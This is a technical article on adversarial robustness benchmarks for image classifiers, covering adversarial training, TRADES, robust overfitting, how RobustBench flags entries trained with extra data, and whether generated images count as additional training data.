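# Separating extra-data gains from method gains on adversarial robustness leaderboards

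## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and the sources of additional images

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, where the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and labelled with one of ten classes, such as frog or truck. An attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8 in either direction. A classifier without special training gets almost every attacked image wrong. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports one whose accuracy fell from 96.4% on the unaltered test images to zero under attack.

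*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under adversarial attack. The entries differ in both training method and number of training images, and rank alone does not separate the effects of the two.

### Training against an attacker

The most robust classifiers nearly all come from adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to fool the current version of the classifier. In symbols, the procedure looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

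$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\ell$ the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and $\epsilon$ the perturbation limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most for each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

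Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation, then repeatedly moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back to the allowed range. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses ten steps of 2/255 each. These repeated steps typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training, so computing power limits what a research group can try.

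Most leaderboard entries use a variant called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already mislabel the clean image, or it may label the clean image correctly but with a decision boundary so close that a small push crosses it. The two error rates add up to the robust error, and TRADES gives each its own term:

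$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the output on the clean image and the output on its worst perturbed copy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. They preferred a value of 6, which *SORA* (2026) still uses for its TRADES runs on CIFAR-10. The second term contains no label, which became important once people wanted to train on unlabelled images.

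### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation limit. Evaluators run attacks because checking every allowed perturbation is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), even for very small networks. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but an image labelled correctly under every attack tried might still be misclassified under a better one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

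RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and designed to need no tuning. Two of its four attacks run PGD with automatic step sizes, one on the usual cross-entropy loss and the other on a loss made from differences between the classifier's raw scores. The third, FAB, minimises the size of the perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs only output scores. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail.

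Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 cases. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Accuracy fell much less for adversarially trained models. The 2018 model by Madry and colleagues dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%, the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%, and the model by Carmon and colleagues from 62.5% to 59.53%. Even a three-point difference can reorder a leaderboard, so figures from different attacks are not comparable.

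### Robust overfitting and the demand for data

Ordinary image classifiers tend to improve or hold steady on test images as training goes on, but adversarially trained ones eventually get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model and saw its error on test images under attack fall to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), then climb to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on three other datasets too. A simple remedy is early stopping, which they did by holding back 1,000 training images and keeping the version of the network that did best on them.

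Early stopping casts doubt on some of the gains credited to new methods. In its original evaluation, TRADES led the 2018 model by more than nine points. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on an early checkpoint, and that the error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when they trained TRADES to the end. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, did slightly better than the best published TRADES figure against the same attack. However, when Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for both methods, they measured robust accuracy of 51.91% for TRADES and 50.80% for plain adversarial training, which suggests that TRADES does provide a gain of about one point.

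Rice and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and two ways of distorting the training images. Only adding new images clearly improved on early stopping. Together with early stopping, the new images cut the error of a smaller network from 46.7% to 40.2%. Theory suggests that the overfitting is avoidable in principle. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that large enough networks can fit perturbed training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, under conditions on the data and the perturbation size. But they prove it by constructing such networks, which does not show that training will find them, and a gap between training and test robustness still remains.

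The best-known argument that robustness needs more data came earlier, from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Under attack, their network classified almost all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. To see whether such a gap could be unavoidable, they analysed a toy problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, in $d$ dimensions. An input of class $y$ is drawn from a Gaussian with mean $y\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, where the unknown vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$.

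In this setting one labelled example is enough for ordinary classification with at most 1% error. Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. For a fixed small $\epsilon$, the number $n$ of examples needed for robust classification satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

with constants $c$ and $c'$. Robust learning therefore needs more examples by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, whatever its model or computing power. The reason is fairly intuitive. A learner with few examples has an estimate of $\theta^*$ that is small in each coordinate, and ordinary classification works because many weak coordinates add up. But an attacker can subtract the entire estimate without exceeding $\epsilon$ anywhere, and then the two classes look the same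 to anyone who has seen only those examples.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues give a second toy problem, with coordinates of only $+1$ or $-1$, in which rounding undoes the attack and one example again suffices. The need for extra examples therefore depends on the kind of data. Their experiments on photographs, however, are consistent with the Gaussian result. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. They also suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may be too few.

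### Where additional images come from

Labelled collections are the obvious source of additional images. Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on ImageNet, a much larger labelled set, before training it on CIFAR-10. Labels are expensive, however, and extra images help almost as much without them. SVHN has a core of 73,000 training images and an official extra set of 531,000. Carmon and colleagues measured 75.3% robust accuracy (at a limit of 4/255) with the core alone, 86.4% with the extra images and their labels, and 86.0% when they replaced the extra labels with a classifier's guesses. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written at the same time, likewise found that unlabelled images bring over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones would.

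The guessed labels are called pseudo-labels. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 training images and used it to label the new ones. The classifier was 96.0% accurate on clean test images. They then did robust training with the TRADES loss, using the pseudo-labels as if they were true. This works because ordinary accuracy is the easy part of the problem; in the Gaussian setting above, they proved that the extra examples can all be unlabelled. The second TRADES term needs no labels, so they also tried using the new images without pseudo-labels, but robust accuracy was only 56.5%, compared with 62.5% with pseudo-labels.

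Their new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million small pictures gathered through search engines, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows nothing from CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these". They removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images and kept the 50,000 pictures per class that the classifier labelled most confidently. The resulting set of 500,000 images has many wrong labels, including many "frogs" and "deer" that are neither, but it became the standard supplement for CIFAR-10.

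Carmon and colleagues credit these images with a gain of 7 points over the published TRADES model, from 55.4% to 62.5% under their own attack. The size of the gain depends a good deal on the baseline. They also trained the same network with TRADES but without the new images. It reached 50.8% with their training settings, which makes the gain nearly 12 points, and 54.1% with the original settings plus early stopping, which makes it a little over 8.

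In mid-2020 the MIT researchers behind 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory category names. The 500,000-image subset stayed in use for a while, but the withdrawal added to the interest in image generators. A generator trained on CIFAR-10's own training set can produce as many new pictures as computing time allows, and an ordinary classifier can pseudo-label them in the same way. In *Adversarial Training* (2024), an overview of the field, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute this shift to the time and expense of collecting large datasets. Most of the top CIFAR entries now use samples from DDPM (2020) or EDM (2022), two diffusion models that make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. RobustBench has an "Extra data" column for entries with additional images, though whether generated images belong in it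 is disputed.

### The attribution problem

Two models from the AutoAttack evaluation show why the ranking is hard to interpret. In model names, "WRN" stands for Wide ResNet, a common type of classifier, and the numbers after it give the network's depth and its width relative to a base version.

| | Rice and colleagues | Carmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 53.42% | 59.53% |
| Method | plain adversarial training | TRADES |
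| Additional images | none | 500,000 |
| Network | WRN-34-20 | WRN-28-10 |
| Training | stopped early | 39,000 steps of 256 images |

The 6.11-point gap reflects differences in method, data, model and training budget, plus any interaction among them, so nobody can tell from these two entries alone whether TRADES contributed five points or none.

Gowal and colleagues trained a series of intermediate models between end points very similar to the two entries. Plain adversarial training gave 52.91% on a WRN-34-20 and 50.80% on the smaller WRN-28-10, a loss of 2.11 points. Training with the 500,000 additional images raised the smaller network to 58.41%, a gain of 7.61 points, and switching to TRADES raised it to 59.45%, a gain of 1.04. The net change is 6.54 points, close to the gap between the two entries. On this path, the step with additional images adds more than the whole gap, the smaller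 network offsets part of that gain, and the change of method adds about one point.

Even this comparison does not separate two of the four unknowns, data and training budget. The run without additional images took 78,000 steps of 128 images, about 10 million image presentations, while the run with them took 19,500 steps of 1,024, about 20 million. The 7.61-point difference therefore reflects both. Doubling the budget of the first run would not cleanly separate them, because longer training on the original 50,000 images leads to robust overfitting.

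## How RobustBench marks and ranks entries trained with additional images

The comparison of the Rice and Carmon entries above relied on details from their papers, such as the number of training steps. The leaderboard itself gives only accuracy figures, the name of a network, a tick or cross for extra data and sometimes a footnote. RobustBench is meant to track "the real progress in adversarial robustness", and Croce and colleagues wanted it to show which ideas for training robust models work best. Whether readers can use it that way depends on what the maintainers record about each entry and how they order the list.

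### From submission to table row

A research group that wants its classifier on the list opens a request in the project's code repository and fills in a template. The classifier has to meet three conditions, all meant to ensure that standard attacks work properly on it:

- Its output must generally respond to small changes in the input, so that an attacker can compute which way to push each pixel. Models that round their inputs fail this test.
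- It must involve no randomness.
- It must not run an optimisation procedure of its own while classifying an image.

Croce and colleagues also require a public paper on the technique and a copy of the trained weights, which can stay private. They sometimes accept an entry without weights if its authors have run AutoAttack themselves, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later. None of these conditions limits the training data, network size or training time.

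The submitter then runs a function from the project's software, which measures accuracy on the 10,000 test images with and without attack and writes both figures to a file. The submitter fills in the rest of the file by hand. The example file in Croce and colleagues' instructions is for the entry by Rice and colleagues. It lists the paper's title, authors, link and venue, the network, the perturbation limit, the robust accuracy that the paper reported (58%) and the lower AutoAttack figure. It also has a true-or-false field named "additional_data", but no field for the number of additional images, their source or the training budget.

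The maintainers repeat the AutoAttack evaluation themselves, and the result hardly varies. When Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on one WRN-28-10 model, they measured a robust accuracy of 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. The maintainers cannot check the extra-data flag this way because a file of trained weights does not list the training images, so the flag depends on the submitter's answer and on what the paper discloses.

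Each leaderboard row has nine columns: rank, method, standard accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, best known robust accuracy, a warning about unreliable evaluation, extra data, architecture and venue. The "Method" column gives the paper's title, with any footnotes underneath, and does not describe the training method, so a paper that contributes several models appears several times under the same title. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has five rows on the CIFAR-10 list, with robust accuracy from 56.66% to 66.56%. These rows differ in network, additional images or both.

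### One order for all entries

RobustBench sorts the table by best known robust accuracy. For most entries this is the AutoAttack figure. If someone finds an attack that fools the classifier more often, the resulting lower accuracy goes into the "best known" column and sets the rank. RobustBench's *Releases* list this sorting among the September 2022 changes.

The choice of accuracy column changes the ranking near the top. In the April 2026 table, RobustBench lists the MeanSparse entry at 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. MeanSparse adds a step to the network that interferes with the attacker's gradients. An attack that replaces this step with a smoother one when computing gradients lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second. The drop is larger for a 2021 entry that attaches a differential-equation block to an existing robust network. Its accuracy is 71.28% under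 AutoAttack, which would put it fifth, but only 64.20% against perturbations transferred from the existing network, which puts it 16th.

AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points further than the gradient-based attacks did. This suggests that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues added the warning after examining a model whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

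The maintainers do a good deal to make the accuracy figures comparable, but they do not adjust the ranking for additional training data. They rank entries with and without additional images together in a single list. Readers can search the list by title, venue or architecture, and Croce and colleagues suggest using the search to compare methods that share an architecture.

This search is of limited use for separating the effect of data from the effect of method. WRN-28-10 is one of the two most common networks on the CIFAR-10 list, with 20 entries, and 16 of them use additional images. The other four, from 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracy of 36.64% or less. They make a poor baseline, because Gowal and colleagues measured 50.80% for plain adversarial training on the same network. By contrast, 20 of the 22 WRN-34-10 entries use no additional images. A reader who compares the best entries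 with and without additional images will therefore usually be comparing different networks as well.

### A tick for external images, a footnote for generated ones

Croce and colleagues flag entries trained with extra data because such data "gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". They add that it is often the set of 500,000 images from Carmon and colleagues. They use footnotes to note other factors that strongly influence the results, such as whether a group was aiming for a small network or for training with little compute.

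In the current table, some entries have a footnote under the title, such as "compressed model" or "focuses on fast adversarial training". Other footnotes mark one entry that combines three networks and several that use a perturbation limit of 7.9/255 instead of 8/255. No footnote gives the number of training steps or the computing time.

RobustBench gives an entry trained with external images a tick under "Extra data". An entry trained with generated images normally gets a cross and a footnote under its title, such as "It uses additional 50M synthetic images in training", where "synthetic" means generated. This disputed convention goes back to at least 2021, when a picture of the leaderboard in the RobustBench paper showed ticks for the first two entries and a cross for the third, with a footnote about one million generated images.

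*Fixing Data Augmentation* has two entries with the same WRN-70-16 network. The one trained with external images has a tick and 66.56% robust accuracy, while the one trained with a million generated images has a cross and 64.20%. A reader who looks only at the marks would assume the second entry used no additional images.

A tick can also mean that a network was trained on external images before its robust training on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, pretrained their model on ImageNet.

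A tick doesn't show how many additional images were used, but when an entry with a cross used generated images, a footnote gives their number. On the CIFAR-10 list, the footnoted amounts range from one million images (eight entries) to 300 million (two entries). Entries with a tick usually used a set of 500,000 images, so the footnoted amounts are 2 to 600 times the size of that set.

### Three classes of entry

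Together, the column and the footnotes divide the entries into three classes. The figures below come from the April 2026 tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and exclude the non-robust model that RobustBench lists last on CIFAR-10 for comparison.

| | Tick | Cross, with footnote on generated images | Cross, without such a footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: number of entries | 26 | 22 | 50 |
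| CIFAR-10: entries in the first 37 places | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: best robust accuracy (rank) | 73.10% (2) | 73.71% (1) | 58.09% (38) |
| CIFAR-10: median robust accuracy | 60.5% | 63.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100: number of entries | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100: best robust accuracy (rank) | 42.25% (2) | 42.66% (1) | 32.52% (13) |

On CIFAR-10, entries with additional images take the first 37 places. The best entry without them, from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), ranks 38th, 15.62 points behind the leader. This gap doesn't isolate the gain from data, because the leader also uses a much larger network, a WRN-94-16 rather than a WRN-34-20. The medians are even less suitable for measuring that gain, because 35 of the 50 entries in the last column date from 2018 to 2020, and AutoAttack broke some of them almost completely.

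Of the 98 entries, 72 have a cross. If a reader keeps only those 72 to see what methods can do with the original 50,000 images, the first 19 entries still use generated images. The best result without additional images ranks 20th among the 72.

Four of the first ten entries have ticks, but all four contain a network trained on generated images. Two are MeanSparse entries. The other two, MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing, mix the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate one. According to their footnotes, the robust network was trained on 50 million generated images. Their ticks may refer to external data used to train the more accurate network. A tick usually means a single network trained robustly with external images, and the highest such entry is from *Fixing Data Augmentation*, in 11th place.

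An older copy of the CIFAR-10 table supports the count. Carlini's *Initial Query*, a test question for language models, includes the 2024 version, which has ticks on 24 of 94 robust models. RobustBench has since added four entries. Two used 300 million generated images and have crosses, and the other two are from MeanSparse.

The list seems to have stopped growing. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel (2026) compared robust and ordinary classifiers using the same 98 models and found none on RobustBench from later than 2024. In September 2025, the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms listed the project's last code change as 31 March 2025. Readers interested in methods from 2025 or 2026 have to consult the papers, where nobody has applied RobustBench's marks.

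CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Its leaderboard shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. All of the first 12 entries have a tick or a footnote on generated images, and the best entry with neither is 10.14 points behind the leader. That entry comes from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), which has three rows on the list. Its WRN-34-10 reaches 31.91% without additional images and 32.52% with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions. Its WRN-28-10, a shallower network, reaches 39.18% with 50 million generated images. RobustBench records both AutoAugment and the generated images in footnotes, although the AutoAugment row is only 0.61 points above the 31.91% row and the generated-image row is about seven points above it.

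### The MeanSparse entries

MeanSparse is a technique for modifying an adversarially trained network. It suppresses small deviations of the network's internal signals from their average values, on the idea that attackers exploit such deviations. It has two entries on the CIFAR-10 list and one on the CIFAR-100 list, and each entry's footnote names the model it modifies. All three original models have crosses, with footnotes about 50 or 300 million generated images, but the MeanSparse versions appear to have ticks.

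The MeanSparse entries appear to be ticked under "Extra data", because their rows have no cross there and the shares Bunzel computed from RobustBench's records fit only if they are ticked. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models (26 of 98) and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models (9 of 38) use additional data. If the MeanSparse entries were not counted as using additional data, the shares would be 24.5% and 21.1%.

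Nothing in the footnotes suggests that the MeanSparse step needs external images. More likely, people interpreted the true-or-false field differently. Someone who submits a network trained on 300 million generated images could reasonably answer "true" to a field called "additional_data", although the usual convention is to answer "false". The differential-equation entry in 16th place has no such mismatch, because both it and the model it builds on have a tick.

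The second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry has a tick and a footnote that does not mention generated images, so it misleadingly looks like a model trained with external images. A reader has to look up the model named in the footnote to find out about the 300 million generated images. If the MeanSparse entries were marked like the models they modify, CIFAR-10 would have 24 ticked and 24 footnoted entries, and CIFAR-100 would have 8 ticked and 11 footnoted. The number of entries without additional images would stay the same.

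These entries also come close to isolating the effect of a method, which is rare on the leaderboard. The modified network has the same training data and nearly the same architecture as the original, so most of the difference between their scores comes from the added step.

| Modified model | AutoAttack: before and after | Best known: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% → 75.28% | 73.71% → 73.10% |
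| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% → 72.08% | 71.07% → 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% → 44.78% | 42.66% → 42.25% |

The step seems to add between one and about two points under AutoAttack. Under the best known attacks, all three modified networks score slightly to moderately lower than the originals. Each figure is an upper bound, so the small losses may not be real, but there is no sign of a method gain.

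### How the marks travel

Much of what people know about RobustBench comes from lists and statistics derived from it, which tend to omit the footnotes. Even the project's own instructions, by Croce and colleagues, omit both the footnotes and the extra-data flag from their tables of the Model Zoo, a collection of downloadable networks from the leaderboard. The tables give only accuracy, architecture and venue. Some model names contain a hint about extra data, such as "extra" for external images or "ddpm_100m" for 100 million images from the DDPM generator. Others, such as "Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16", contain none, although that model used 50 million generated images.

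Carlini asks a language model to extract the best defence of each year, with no condition on data, which is a small example of how people read the single list. In the copy of the table supplied with the question, the yearly records mix two kinds of model, because the 2018 entry was trained on CIFAR-10 alone and the best entry for every year from 2019 to 2024 uses additional images.

*VanillaBench* shows how this affects research that builds on the leaderboard. Bunzel describes the flag as recording whether a model had "additional data beyond the standard training set". The reported shares match the ticked entries alone, although this description, taken literally, would also cover generated images. Counting generated images raises the share of models with additional data from 26.5% to 49.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.7% to 50.0% on CIFAR-100. Readers of the published percentages would conclude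 that about three-quarters of the models used only the standard training images, when the true share is about half. Bunzel warns that a "no extra data" filter can miss some kinds of outside data, but the warning concerns the flag on Papers with Code, the site that supplied the figures for ordinary classifiers.

The understatement matters for Bunzel's subject, the clean accuracy that robust models give up. The leading CIFAR-10 entry is marked with a cross, although it was trained with 300 million generated images, and it classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. The most robust entry without additional images classifies 86.10% correctly. Anyone who used the flag to select models trained only on the standard set would include the leading entry, and would underestimate how much clean accuracy robust models give up when no additional images are available.

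## Whether generated images count as extra data

RobustBench lists its leading CIFAR-10 entry as using no extra data, although the entry used 300 million generated images in training, 6,000 times the 50,000 in the original training set. The listing is correct if "extra data" means photographs from outside CIFAR-10, but not if it includes any additional training images. The definition determines whether some of the largest gains on the leaderboard count as better use of a fixed dataset or as the effect of a larger one.

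### The case for "no"

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe how to train a robust classifier with generated images. (Gowal also led the 2020 study that compared TRADES with plain adversarial training.) The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an image generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
2. Draw many images from the generator and pseudo-label each one with the ordinary classifier.
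3. Train the robust classifier on a mixture of original and generated images.

Write $S$ for the original training set, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the distribution of generated images and $g(x)$ for the pseudo-label of image $x$. The third step then looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)\Big]$$

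The mixing factor $\alpha$ is the share of original images. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting $\alpha = 0$ trains the classifier only on generated images. The experiments used the TRADES loss and generated images sampled in advance, one million in most runs.

This procedure uses only the original images, their labels and random numbers, which is the main argument for giving these entries the cross that marks no extra data. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used only generators trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, and they checked this with the builders of the two generators they had downloaded. They call the samples "data-driven augmentations" and compare them with hand-designed distortions such as CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Wang, Pang and colleagues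 (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, likewise call generated data a type of "learning-based data augmentation". Nobody counts cropped or flipped copies of the training images as extra data, and on this view a generator is a more elaborate way to make such copies.

### What the data-processing inequality implies

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, put the point in terms of information: generated images "introduce no more information beyond the original labeled data". The formal basis for such statements is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $\Theta$ stand for everything unknown about how real images and labels are distributed, $S$ for the training set and $G$ for the generated images with their pseudo-labels. The mutual information $I(\Theta; S)$ measures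 how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $\Theta$. Since $G$ depends on $\Theta$ only through $S$, plus random noise,

$$I(\Theta; G) \le I(\Theta; S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\Theta; S, G) = I(\Theta; S) + I(\Theta; G \mid S) = I(\Theta; S)$$

The term $I(\Theta; G \mid S)$ is zero because, given the original images $S$, the generated images $G$ add only noise. Adding 100 million generated images to the originals therefore adds no information about real images. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that internal randomness adds no information about the source unless it is tied to something correlated with that source.

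In the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, every algorithm with too few examples has a robust error of nearly one half. This includes any algorithm that fits a generator to those examples and trains on the generated samples, so generated data cannot bring the error below this bound.

Generated images may still be useful, because the data processing inequality limits the information in the data, not how much of it a given learner extracts. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) makes this distinction for classification. Processing the input cannot improve the optimal Bayes classifier, which knows the true distribution and makes the best possible guess. But Turgeman and Tirer prove that in a two-class problem, for any finite number of training examples, some processing step improves the trained classifier's accuracy. Their theorem is about steps such as removing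 noise from the input, so it applies to generated training images only by analogy.

Limited computing power also affects how much a network can learn from its data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that Shannon's measure of information gives odd answers about learning partly because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation. They propose a different quantity, epiplexity, for what a computationally limited observer can learn from data. An adversarially trained network is a limited observer. It takes tens of thousands of gradient steps and, on 50,000 images, starts to overfit well before training ends. If generated images improve the network, it was not using all the information in the original images.

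The inequality is a sound reason to separate generated images from external ones, which add new information about $\Theta$, but it doesn't help separate data gains from method gains. TRADES, early stopping and CutMix also only process the original 50,000 images, so by this standard they belong in the same class as a generator.

### Which generated images help

Gowal and colleagues also worked out that, for a network of limited capacity, training on generated images would be as good as training on the true distribution of real ones if the pseudo-labels were correct on every realistic image and the generator's distribution matched the real one exactly.

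For a network of unlimited capacity, the match can be much looser. The generator must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image, and it must never produce an image that lies within the perturbation limit of a realistic one but gets a different pseudo-label. The labels then never conflict, so the network can fit the perturbed generated images perfectly. Because these cover all realistic images, the network also classifies real images correctly.

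Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, but that seems to be enough. The ordinary classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels was 95.68% accurate on the test images. When Gowal and colleagues replaced it with one that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-70-16 still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier model without additional images. The conditions don't settle the dispute over definitions, because they concern only what the generator produces, and a generator trained on millions of outside photographs could meet them equally well.

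The most useful experiment for the dispute uses the crudest generator, a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the 5,000 training images of each class. It produced 100,000 images per class, all coloured blurs. Adding these to the training of a WRN-28-10 improved robust accuracy at every share of original images between 50% and 90%. The largest gain was 0.93 points, at 80%. That is not large next to the variation between runs (ten runs without generated images gave 54.44% ± 0.39), but the improvement across the whole range makes luck less likely. A Gaussian contains hardly any information about photographs beyond the averages and correlations in the training set, so the gain is fairly good evidence that repackaging the original data can help by itself.

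Better generators help much more. Each row below is for a WRN-28-10, and each generator supplied one million images. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, and BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks. FID is a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
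| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

All five generators supply the same number of images, so quantity cannot be why one adds 0.93 points and another adds 6.29. The classifier did better when trained only on DDPM images than when trained only on the 50,000 real ones.

For their main result, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs and raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 66.10%. One million images had given 63.58%. They report the 8.96-point gain as the largest so far "without using any additional external data". RobustBench ranks models with and without external data separately, and in their copy of the ranking the new model would lead both lists, since the best entry with external data stood at 65.87%. But the baseline was trained for only 200 epochs, according to Wang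 and colleagues, so the gain can't be attributed to the added images alone.

The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, which has over a million real training images. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, five million DDPM images raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 40.04% to 42.31% after 100 epochs, but only from 44.44% to 45.30% after 200. A smaller ResNet-50 gained 0.18 points. Generated images seem to help most where real ones are scarce, and longer training may replace part of their effect.

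### Proxy distributions

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, reached similar results at about the same time. They call the generator's output a proxy distribution and ask how much robustness carries over from it to real images. They define the robustness of a classifier $h$ on a distribution $D$ as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that $h$ gets wrong:

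$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x', x)\Big]$$

If the proxy $\tilde D$ has the same class proportions as $D$, then for every classifier

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. For each class, this measures the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to match the distribution of real images, and the result is averaged over classes. When this distance is small enough, a classifier that is robust on the generated images is therefore nearly as robust on real ones.

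Nobody can compute this distance from samples alone, so they built a substitute. They adversarially trained a network to tell generated from real images under perturbation, and measured how fast its accuracy fell as the perturbations grew. A quick fall means the two distributions are close. To test the measure, for each of seven generators, they trained a ResNet-18 on one million generated images and no real ones. The substitute ranked all seven generators in the right order, while FID wrongly put StyleGAN ahead of DDPM. The network trained on DDPM images reached 53.1% on the real test set, compared with 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real images. The other six generators gave between 32.4% and 45.0%, so images from most of the generators were worse than the originals when used alone.

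Sehwag and colleagues raised a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% without generated images to 60.6% by mixing in DDPM images, but with StyleGAN images it reached only 52.5%. They paired each real image in a batch with a generated one, which doubled the training time, so the 7.5-point gain also reflects longer training. Gowal and colleagues did gain from StyleGAN2, perhaps because they tuned the mixing share separately for each generator.

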